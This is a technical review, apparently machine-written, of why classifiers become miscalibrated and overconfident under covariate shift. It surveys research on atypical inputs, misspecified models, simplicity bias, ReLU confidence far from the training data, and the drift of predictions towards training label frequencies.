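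The stretched inputs suggest that the classifier goes wrong because it ignores how the perpendicular part of an input affects the true logit. Among inputs that get the same confidence, this part is larger in those farther from the centre.

The proof requires a large sample and true weights that are short enough, which keeps the true probabilities close to 50%. It also gives little information about the size of the effect. With 100 input variables, the most atypical fifth of standard normal inputs lie only about 10% farther from the centre than the average input, a stretch of about 1.1, far less than the 3 or 5 in the table. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much a large shift would reduce accuracy.

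Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a classifier should report atypicality along with confidence, since either level of confidence can have more than one explanation. They illustrate this with pictures:

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Usually reliable, such as a golden retriever that resembles many training images | Possibly overconfident, such as a toy hog unlike any training image |
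| Low confidence | Often ambiguous, such as a picture that could count as a hog or a comic book | Likely to be inaccurate and miscalibrated, such as an origami hog |

The experiments on real classifiers measured atypicality by fitting a normal distribution to each class's internal features, taken from just before the network's logits. An image is atypical if its features have a low density under all of these distributions. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100. ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others, and its groups are defined by how rare the class is, not by the individual image.

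| Group | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on CIFAR-100 | ECE on ImageNet-LT | Accuracy on ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical fifth | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Second | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 59% |
| Third | 4.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 48% |
| Fourth | 4.2% | 25.7% | 17.1% | 31% |
| Most atypical fifth | 7.8% | 37.1% | 32.4% | 11% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. But when Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared inputs within the same range of confidence, the classifier was less accurate and more overconfident on the atypical ones. This comparison is the closest to the theory, because differences in confidence between the two groups can't explain the result.

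The pattern is not perfectly regular. On a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes, the ECE was 15.2% in the third group and 9.8% in the fourth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, measuring how typical a prompt was by the probability the model gave it. On film reviews, the ECE rose from 2.3% in the most typical quarter to 6.3% in the most atypical, and accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. On news articles, the ECE fell from 18.0% to 16.5% and then rose to 20.2%.

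The results for rare classes are also weaker evidence about covariate shift than they may appear, because P(y|x) changes between training and test. The classes in ImageNet-LT are equally common in the test set but not in the training set, so an image that could belong to either a common or a rare class is more likely to belong to the rare one in the test set than in training. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results don't have this problem, but they can't show why the atypical images were harder. Some may be blurred or ambiguous, and others may lie where the learned boundary is wrong.

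### A model too simple for the whole input space

A larger sample brings the learned weights closer to the true ones only if true weights exist. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no function in its family equals the true label probabilities, training selects the function that fits best where most training examples are.

Suppose a disease is likely at both low and high values of a blood marker x, and the true logit is (x − 5)² − 4. The true boundaries are at x = 3 and x = 7, and patients between them are more likely to be healthy. Suppose also that the training patients are spread evenly between 6 and 8, where the true logit is nearly linear. Logistic regression fits a logit of about 3.8 · (x − 7) + 0.15, and its probabilities in that range are within 4 percentage points of the true ones.

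At x = 3, however, the same line gives a logit of −15, so the classifier is practically certain that the patient is healthy, although the true probability of disease is 50%. At x = 2, the true probability is 99.3%, but the logit is −19. A million more training patients with values between 6 and 8 would not move the line. Even if one training patient in 1,000 had a value of 2, the logit there would rise only to about −18, because these patients would be too few to affect the average loss much.

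The wedge in the previous section had the same cause.

Dockès and colleagues cite Shimodaira's result that, under covariate shift, a correctly specified model trained in the ordinary way still gives the best possible predictions if it has enough data. This result does not hold for a misspecified model. Dockès and colleagues simulate an example in which two measurements separate patients from healthy people, and the later population is older than the training population. A classifier with a straight boundary did poorly on the older people, while one with a flexible boundary did well.

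The smoking data from UK Biobank gave similar results. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can represent complicated boundaries, outperformed a linear model both with and without a shift in age. Weighting the training examples by their density ratio improved the linear model after the shift but made gradient boosting worse. Dockès and colleagues explain that the flexible model had already learned the right boundary for both young and old people, so the weights only made its estimates noisier. A linear model has to trade accuracy in some regions of the input space for accuracy in others, and the weights move that trade-off in favour of the later population.

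These results contradict the intuition that a simple model is safer when inputs might change. However, they cover only predictive performance, not how confident the linear model was in its additional errors.

A more flexible model can also be confidently wrong where training data are sparse. In the blood-marker example, adding x² to the inputs of logistic regression would make the model correctly specified, and with enough patients between 6 and 8 it would find both boundaries. But it would have to infer the boundary at x = 3 from a slight curvature in the training range. With 1,000 training patients, the standard error of its logit at x = 3 is about 7, so it could be highly confident of either label even though the true probability there is 50%. Reducing the standard error to 0.7 would take about 100,000 patients. The model's error at x = 3 therefore varies from sample to sample and shrinks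 slowly as the sample grows, whereas the straight-line model makes the same large error every time.

### Several boundaries that fit equally well

Large neural networks can represent very complicated boundaries, so misspecification is less of a concern for them. But many different functions fit the training data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Networks tend to learn simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. This bias often helps, and some researchers use it to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new data from the same distribution.

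Simplicity bias can also cause errors on atypical inputs. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A classifier that uses only colour will be right about nearly all of them, but will mistake polar bears for swans. Using shape would work for polar bears too, but it requires a more complicated boundary.

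The datasets built to study this contain several features that each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. One threshold on the simplest feature separates the labels. Along a more complex feature, the labels alternate across five intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds. The standard dataset has one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and a random rotation mixes them so that no single input variable corresponds to a feature.

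After training a network, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the examples, which removed any relation between those features and the label. They then measured how well the logits still ranked examples of one label above those of the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5. Shuffling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits. The result was the same for three kinds of network, and with 249 complex features instead of 49.

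When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex features. So neither misspecification nor a small sample explains why the original networks learned only the simple feature.

Shah and colleagues found the same with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was always 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their logits, but replacing the digits made them useless. Yet the photographs alone were enough for one of these networks to reach 95.4% accuracy.

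The training data contain no images of a 0 above a truck, and are consistent with either the digit or the vehicle determining the label. If the vehicle determines it, the network misclassifies such an image, and is as confident as it would be with a car in the picture, because its logit doesn't depend on the vehicle. Shah and colleagues argue that a network should be confident only when all the predictive features agree, and that simplicity bias prevents this. Testing on held-out images from the training distribution can't reveal the problem, since digit and vehicle agree in all of them. More training images of the same kind wouldn't help either, because the developers would need at least some in which the two disagree.

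Simplicity bias can even reduce accuracy on the training distribution. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complex feature, now with seven intervals, still predicted all of them. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on held-out data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced this to 50%. The networks had fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training labels, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature could not predict, instead of learning a complex feature that predicted every label.

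Averaging several independently trained networks, a common way to get more cautious probabilities, didn't solve the problem because the average still depended only on the simplest feature. Disagreement between networks is a useful warning only if they have learned different functions, and these had all learned nearly the same one.

These datasets are artificial, and their simple features are unusually clean. Theoretical work has since shown that the effect doesn't depend on the details of these examples, at least in networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues proved it for a dataset with one simple feature, one three-interval feature and many irrelevant variables. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves it for a much broader family of datasets. The proof assumes that the features are independent given the label, that a threshold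 on one feature separates the two labels with a gap between them, and that no threshold on any other feature does. If the network is extremely wide and training converges, its output depends only on that one feature, even if many other features could also classify the data perfectly.

Morwani and colleagues also found that networks trained on real photographs, including a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, depended on only a small part of the information in the input, although the rest was enough to train another accurate network.

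Both proofs require a single threshold or straight boundary that separates the training data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, removed this requirement for networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, some hidden units line up in a few directions, while the rest grow so slowly that they contribute almost nothing. These directions depend on the data but not on the number of units. Tsoy and Konstantinov also studied data in four clusters where opposite clusters share a label, so no straight line can separate the labels. They showed that the network keeps only these directions to the end of training. This result relies on an assumption about a network with four hidden units, and they supported that assumption with simulations.

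Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested how much a network still encodes about the more complex feature. Each training image combined a digit with a photograph from the CIFAR-10 class assigned to that digit. Later images paired digits and photographs at random. They trained a logistic regression on the network's internal features for these randomly paired images to recognise the photograph's class. It reached at most about 45% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The same features were enough to identify the digit 99% of the time.

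Longer training didn't help. In one version of the test, accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the training data. Much of the information needed to correct the network's boundary was therefore missing or hard to recover, and the problem wasn't just that the final layer gave the photograph a small weight. The bias also persisted when Tsoy and Konstantinov made the agreement between digits and photographs imperfect, which is closer to real data.

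### Whether more parameters make a model less robust

Larger models leave more possible boundaries open, but they do not necessarily do worse under covariate shift. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) proves that, for one type of model, adding parameters beyond the number needed to fit the training data never increases the error on the shifted distribution. This holds for both the systematic part of the error and the part that varies from one training sample to the next. The model predicts a number instead of a label. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. The proof assumes that the number of input variables is very large and that the inputs follow a normal distribution whose spread in different directions changes with the shift.

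This is compatible with simplicity bias, because the training data in the two settings contain different information. Normally distributed inputs usually vary in every direction, so the data contain at least some information about each direction's effect. In the images with digits and vehicles, two features always agree, so no amount of such data can separate their effects. The fixed first layer may also matter, since it can't adapt to the simplest feature during training. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Morwani and colleagues also found simplicity bias in networks whose first layer hardly changes, though only for a more specialised dataset.

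The theorem about random features agrees with the UK Biobank results, in which the more flexible model did better after a shift. But both are about prediction error, and a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. Bai and colleagues point out that Guo and colleagues had found that making neural networks deeper and wider increased their overconfidence even when it improved their accuracy.

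## Why confidence can stay high away from the training data, and when it falls

A misplaced boundary does less harm if the classifier's confidence is low wherever training examples were rare. Logistic regression has no mechanism for lowering it there, and many neural networks become almost certain of one label if an input is extreme enough. Neural networks do become less confident on many unfamiliar images, but often not by enough.

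### Distance from the boundary

In logistic regression, the logit is

z = w · x + b = (length of w) × (distance of x from the learned boundary),

where the distance is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The length of w is the slope of the logit.

Suppose w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −2, so that the slope is 2. The inputs (2, 1) and (10, −5) are both 1 unit from the boundary, so both have a logit of 2 and a confidence of 88%. Their confidence would be the same even if the training data contained thousands of examples around (2, 1) and none near (10, −5). Training examples influence w and b, but the formula has no term for the number of examples near x.

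Confidence rises with distance from the boundary, to 98% at 2 units and 99.995% at 5 units. Most paths away from the training data also lead away from the boundary, so confidence usually rises along them.

### How training steepens the boundary

If the two classes overlap in the training data, some examples lie on the wrong side of any straight boundary. Their loss grows as the slope increases, so a finite slope gives the lowest total loss. But if a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, doubling w lowers the loss on every training example, so no finite slope is best.

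Suppose x is a single number and the label is 1 whenever x is above 0.5, without noise. The training examples lie symmetrically on both sides of a gap, and the nearest ones are at −1 and 1. Any boundary inside the gap separates them. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step that lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps on separable data the weights are

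w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 for its own label, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The boundary therefore settles as far as possible from the nearest training examples, while the slope keeps growing. In the example, ŵ is 1 and the boundary settles at 0. If we ignore ρ(t), the logit is x · ln t, so the odds of label 1 are t^x.

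| Training steps | Slope | Log loss at x = 1 | Confidence at x = 0.1 | Confidence at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6.9 | 0.001 | 67% | 89% |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 0.000000001 | 89% | 99.8% |

The classifier predicts label 1 at both x = 0.1 and x = 0.3, where the true label is 0. The training data don't show where in the gap the label changes. Someone who considered every position for that change between −1 and 1 equally likely would give label 1 a probability of 65% at x = 0.3, however long the training ran.

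Temperature scaling on held-out data from the training distribution would make this overconfidence worse. The classifier makes no errors on that data, so the smallest available temperature gives the lowest log loss, and using it would raise confidence further.

The slope grows slowly (doubling it requires squaring the number of training steps), but the effect is visible in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 without a penalty on large weights and kept training long after it had fitted the data.

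| Passes through the data | Length of final-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

On the validation images, which the network had not trained on, it made fewer errors but its log loss more than doubled. Dividing the loss by the error rate gives about 4 per misclassified image after 50 passes and 13 after 4,000. These are upper limits on the average loss per misclassified image, because correctly classified images also contribute some loss. A loss of 13 corresponds to a probability of about 2 in a million for the correct label.

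Soudry and colleagues argue that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise developers to use the validation error to decide when to stop training. This is good advice if only the labels matter, but the probabilities were worse after 4,000 passes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that late training on separable data mostly makes the weights longer and changes their direction only slowly. So the extra training adds much more to confidence than to the evidence about where the boundary should be.

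The theorem covers linear models trained without a penalty on large weights, since such a penalty makes the best slope finite. It also applies to the final layer of a network if the features entering it are separable and stop changing. Other training methods can settle on a different boundary, as Soudry and colleagues found with Adam, a variant of gradient descent.

In recent classifiers, confidence still rises very steeply away from the decision boundary. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that the median confidence of its CIFAR-10 classifier was above 99.999%. Yet on its three datasets, between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs had a gap of less than 1 between the two highest logits, or odds of less than about 2.7 to 1. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) proposes a classifier that refines its prediction in several steps and uses the same final layer at each. Larger weights in that layer would raise the loss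 on the early, rough predictions, which limits how much the weights grow.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These units divide the input space into a finite number of polytopes, which are convex regions with flat sides. Within each polytope, no unit switches between zero and positive output, so the network computes a single linear function plus a constant.

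For example, a small network with a single input might have the logit

z = 2 · max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x − 2).

The logit is 0 for negative x, rises with a slope of 2 until x = 2, and then falls with a slope of −1. At x = 2 the network gives label 1 a probability of 98%. Confidence falls to 50% at x = 6, then rises for the other label, reaching 98% at x = 10 and 99.995% at x = 16. The slope stays at −1 for all larger x because no further units change it.

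Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for almost every x, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as α grows.

The proof first shows that the ray eventually stays in one polytope. Each polytope is convex, so it contains the whole stretch of the ray between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot return to a polytope it has left, and since there are finitely many polytopes, it must stay in the last one it enters.

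In that last polytope, the logit of label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is a weight vector and a_k a constant. Let k be the label with the largest v_k · x. Its confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(v_k − v_l) · x + a_l − a_k)),

where the sum runs over all other labels l. Every (v_k − v_l) · x is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks to 0 as α grows.

The theorem requires that no two labels have the same weight vector in the polytope. Otherwise, they could tie for the largest logit all along the ray, as they do in the small example for negative x, where confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues consider this requirement very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Even when the weight vectors differ, a ray could run exactly parallel to a boundary, but such rays are a vanishingly small share of all rays.

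The proof doesn't depend on the training data, so the theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Separable classes and long training can make confidence rise sooner, but they aren't necessary. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the rise, since dividing the logits by 10 only means that the input has to go about ten times as far to reach the same confidence.

Some other models become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also considered networks whose logits are weighted sums of terms that decay with the distance to each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to 0, so all labels get nearly the same probability.

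Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to inputs that become extreme in only one variable, such as a single laboratory value. They showed that four common measures of uncertainty then settle at fixed levels. These are the highest softmax probability, the spread of the probabilities across several networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and how much a prediction depends on which network made it. The result holds for single networks and for groups of networks whose predictions are averaged.

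For a single network, confidence again tends to 100% if the variable affects each label's logit differently. For a group of networks, confidence can level off lower. If the probability of label 1 tends to 100% in four of five networks and to 0% in the fifth, the average tends to 80%. Disagreement between networks can thus reduce confidence, but beyond some point the disagreement stops increasing with distance.

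Ulmer and Cinà assume that every variable affects every logit in the final polytope. This assumption fails if a learned boundary runs parallel to the axis along which the input moves. In one of their examples, with two crescent-shaped classes, about 6% of the plotted points violated it. Their plots showed large open areas of constant certainty, though there were fewer for a group of networks trained to differ from one another.

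These theorems concern ReLU and similar units, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether they extend to GELU, a smooth alternative common in language models. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *Exactness at Inference* by fitting small GELU networks to x² between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network normally contains units that grow in each direction. The outputs of 14 of the 15 trained networks grew without limit on both sides. These networks predicted numbers instead of labels, but a logit that grew in the same way would also produce near-certain predictions.

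Confidence can approach its limit over a long or a short distance. Hein and colleagues started from images of random noise and increased α until confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models in which time is an input. It reports that predictions can reach their limiting distribution within a few years after the last time points available to the model.

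### Near-certainty around single training examples

Confidence can also be too high close to the training data. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, measured confidence around 5,000 training images from each of several datasets. They trained five kinds of network until each made no errors on these images. For each image, they found the distance to the nearest training image with a different label, moved up to half that distance in 500 random directions, and averaged the probability the network gave the original label.

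The average confidence stayed close to 100% until they had gone 20% to 30% of the way. This held for all the networks and datasets, with little variation between images. So a single training example was enough to make a network almost certain throughout a region around it.

The smallest distance to a differently labelled image was about 10 units. Moving a correctly labelled image 30% of that distance in a random direction changes each of its 3,072 colour values by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Such faint noise wouldn't change what the image shows, so a classifier should remain confident.

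The same experiment with random labels is stronger evidence of a problem. Chidambaram and Ge gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, so all ten labels were equally likely. The right confidence was therefore 10%, but the networks were nearly 100% confident in the label each training image had been given.

Classes can overlap in real data. Suppose 70% of the patients with similar test results are ill. A network that fits every training label with near-total confidence, both at the example and around it, will confidently predict illness near some of these patients and health near others. Chidambaram and Ge proved that, for a broad class of distributions with overlapping classes, networks with this behaviour are asymptotically no better calibrated than a random classifier, even after temperature scaling with a temperature chosen using the true probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the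 logits by the same number, so it can't lower confidence only where classes overlap if the logits are equally large elsewhere.

The plateau depends on the training method. It disappeared when Chidambaram and Ge used Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. This gives the network examples from between the classes, labeled with intermediate probabilities.

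### Drift towards the training label frequencies

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image can't move along a ray forever. They therefore also measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on valid images unlike the training data.

| Training data | Own test images | Images from another dataset | Random noise | Noise adjusted to raise confidence |
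|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (house numbers) | 61.4% | 100% |

Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images in every row, except when Hein and colleagues searched for changes to the noise that would raise it. Confidence was still far too high, since a picture of a house number has no correct label among the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. A bounded range of pixel values excludes the inputs for which the theorem guarantees confident errors, but such errors can still occur within that range.

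*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) argues that the fall in confidence is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions drift towards the best single prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with log loss, that prediction matches the label frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each.

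The experiments used eight datasets, six with labels and two with numbers to predict. The shifts included:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise
- drawings and other renditions of objects that the network had only seen in photographs
- pictures of office and household items in new styles
- new subclasses of familiar classes of animals and objects
- Amazon reviews by new users
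- skin images from patients in other countries, and blurred faces

To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the new ones. They then averaged the probability it gave each new input of being new. This average is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. They used the KL divergence to measure how far a network's predictions were from the training label frequencies, with 0 meaning the two are equal. With ten equally common labels, the divergence is 2.30 if the network gives one label a probability of 100%, and 1.36 if it gives one label 80% and spreads the rest evenly over the others.

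On all eight datasets, predictions were closer to the training label frequencies (or to the best constant number) on less familiar inputs. The pattern held for image networks and a language network, and for three loss functions. With one of these losses, networks predicted a number and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation grew as inputs became less familiar, so the explanation can't simply be that all outputs shrink.

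#### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal features. Each layer multiplies its features by a weight matrix and adds constants. After training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along these. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly in other directions, so the multiplication shrinks them. This repeats across layers until the constants dominate the output. When they removed the features from a late layer, the constants alone produced a prediction close to the training label frequencies.

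They observed the shrinking in networks given rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 photographs and ImageNet drawings, and proved a version of it for deep ReLU networks whose only constant term is in the final layer. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a different kind of analysis and similarly finds that training has only weak or ambiguous effects on a network's output in directions that the training data didn't cover. In its experiments on digits, accuracy was already poor on inputs near the training distribution and got worse farther away.

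Shrinking the features has much the same effect as raising the temperature. If the constants are negligible, halving the features is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 2. The network in effect applies a temperature to each input that depends on how well the input matches the learned features. No step in training adjusts this temperature to the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

#### Exceptions and limits of the evidence

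Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, they slightly changed images of digits so that a network misclassified them. The changed images had larger features than the originals, and the network's predictions moved away from the label frequencies. The second was a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. Blur made its features smaller, but scattered bright and dark pixels made them larger and raised its age estimates. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. Both results fit the proposed mechanism, since an unfamiliar input that strongly activates the learned features should get a confident prediction.

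The Amazon result is weaker than the others. To enlarge the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews by new users that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident in their errors even without a shift, so selecting errors would bring the predictions closer to the label frequencies anyway. Kang and colleagues also point out that their measure of distance is informative only if the labels are about equally common in all the sets of inputs.

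Predictions that drift towards the training label frequencies become cautious only if no label dominates the training data. If 95% of the training patients were healthy, a disease classifier that predicted only the label frequencies for unfamiliar patients would be 95% confident that each one is healthy. In a population where 30% are ill, that confidence would be 25 percentage points too high.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the drift could improve decisions. Their networks could abstain for a reward of 0 or name a class for a reward of 1 if right and −4 if wrong, so answering was worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeded 80%. They trained networks to predict the reward of each action. For these networks, the best constant prediction favoured abstaining, and they abstained more often on less familiar images. Their advantage in reward over ordinary classifiers increased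 as the shift grew. They still received less reward than an ideal policy, whose temperature Kang and colleagues fitted using labelled images from the shifted distribution.

### Overlap in the final layer

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, also argue that softmax confidence is more informative than commonly thought. They studied how well it separates a network's own test images from images in unrelated datasets. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Ordinary networks scored between 75% and 99%, and methods designed to capture uncertainty usually added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

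Their explanation resembles that of Kang and colleagues. A deep network extracts the features that distinguish its classes, and unrelated images rarely contain these features in the usual strength and combination. In one experiment, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns that the network classified with the highest confidence all had something in common with the predicted digit.

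Confidence away from the training data also depends on how the learned boundaries are arranged. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three digits, with the final layer's weights fixed in different arrangements. All the networks classified about 99% of the digits correctly, but they differed in how well their confidence separated digits from images of clothing. The separation score was 98.9% with evenly spread weight vectors and 70% to 74% with three less even arrangements.

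Pearce and colleagues think that pictures of two-dimensional examples have misled people. With only two input variables, there are few features to extract, and the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to make a training example larger. Larger inputs produce larger features and higher confidence. The equivalent for images would be to brighten a digit's pixels, but few people would call the result unfamiliar, and the pixels would soon reach their maximum value.

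They then asked why confidence sometimes fails to identify unfamiliar images. An image's features may lie far from those of all training images but also far from the learned boundary, so the network extrapolates with high confidence. Alternatively, its features may coincide with those of training images, in which case no method that uses only the final layer could tell them apart. To separate these causes, they replaced confidence with an estimate of how common the features were among training images. They attributed the failures this corrected to extrapolation, and the remaining gap to 100% to overlap.

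| Training data | Score of softmax confidence | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap was the larger cause on average, but extrapolation was larger for the two simplest datasets. The split between the two causes is approximate. Overlap is a remainder, so it includes any errors in the estimate of how common the features are. The points attributed to extrapolation include cases in which the training images were ambiguous and rightly received low confidence.

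Overlap matters for errors near the true boundary because two inputs with the same final features get the same logits. In an extreme case, some of Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the vehicle below a digit. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, networks first trained on ImageNet avoided nearly all overlap. However, those tests used satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which are easy to tell apart. Under covariate shift, the new inputs may differ from the training data much less than those images did from one another.

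The scores also don't measure calibration, as Pearce and colleagues acknowledge. A network that gave every familiar image 99.9% confidence and every unfamiliar one 99% would score perfectly, but it would still be badly overconfident if it classified only half of the unfamiliar images correctly.

### Whether the findings conflict

The same network can be highly confident far along a ray and still lose confidence on unfamiliar images. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number. Suppose a familiar input has a two-class logit of 5, and an unfamiliar input of the same length has a logit of 0.5 because the network computes smaller features for it. Confidence is 99% for the familiar input and 62% for the unfamiliar one. Making the unfamiliar input ten times longer raises its logit to 5 and its confidence to 99%. The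 proof by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited length, while Hein and colleagues let the length grow.

Which result is more relevant therefore depends on how the inputs change. Laboratory values, incomes and time since diagnosis can go well beyond the training range, whereas a new style of drawing changes the pattern of pixels but not their range. Rocha and colleagues likewise conclude that both findings are correct in their own settings. They add that softmax probabilities can't diverge because they stay between 0 and 1. A diverging logit still produces a probability close to 1, so this limit doesn't protect a classifier from overconfidence.

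A network's design can limit how large its outputs grow. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) examines layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and spread for each input. This largely cancels the effect of making an input larger. The paper proves that a single such layer keeps the average output of infinitely wide networks bounded, however far an input is from the training data. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training datasets. In experiments with ordinary small networks, the outputs levelled off with normalisation and continued along a straight line without it.

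But a bounded logit can still be large, and a bound of 10 would allow 99.995% confidence. The theorem also concerns networks that predict numbers and minimise squared error, which has a finite best solution. With log loss on separable classes, even the logits of the training examples keep growing as training continues. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data equally well but have unbounded outputs. Nor do features need normalisation to shrink on unfamiliar images, since Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking in networks with layer normalisation, with another kind of normalisation, and with none.

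None of this work shows that confidence falls as much as accuracy. If a shift reduces average confidence from 95% to 75% and accuracy from 95% to 55%, the predictions have moved towards the label frequencies, but average confidence now exceeds accuracy by 20 points, where before the two were equal. The same can happen in a wedge between the learned and true boundaries, where smaller logits reduce confidence but the wrong label still has the highest logit.

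## When a change of inputs breaks calibration

A covariate shift can make a perfectly calibrated classifier overconfident or underconfident, or leave it calibrated. The outcome depends on which inputs the classifier gives the same confidence and how the shift changes their relative frequencies.

### A classifier that is right at every input

No covariate shift can harm the calibration of a classifier that gives every input its true probability. Write f(x) for the classifier's probability of label 1, and suppose that f(x) = P(y = 1 | x) for every x. Among the later inputs that get the probability s, the share with label 1 is

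P_shifted(y = 1 | f(x) = s) = E_shifted[P(y = 1 | x) | f(x) = s] = E_shifted[f(x) | f(x) = s] = s.

The first step averages the true probability over all inputs that get the output s. The second step replaces the true probability with the classifier's output, which is allowed because P(y|x) is the same before and after the shift. The result is an average of numbers that all equal s, so changing the weights does not change the average.

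"Every input" has to include inputs that the training distribution never produces. The classifier in the wedge example was right at every training input, all of which had x1 below 0. Suppose that after the shift, half of the inputs it classifies with 98% confidence still have x1 below 0, a quarter lie at (1.5, 1) and a quarter lie at (1.5, −1). Accuracy is 98% in the first group, 12% in the second and almost 100% in the third, so it is 77% overall.

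A theorem in Tasche's *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) implies that a calibrated classifier stays calibrated under every covariate shift only if it gives each input its true probability of label 1. This holds even if we consider only shifts towards inputs that the training distribution can produce. To see why, suppose that the later inputs all come from the group for which the classifier's probability is too high, in the same relative proportions as in training. This is a covariate shift, and the classifier's average probability is now higher than the share of inputs with label 1, so it is no longer calibrated. To rule this out, the group must have probability zero in training, and the same argument applies to the inputs for which the classifier's probability is too low.

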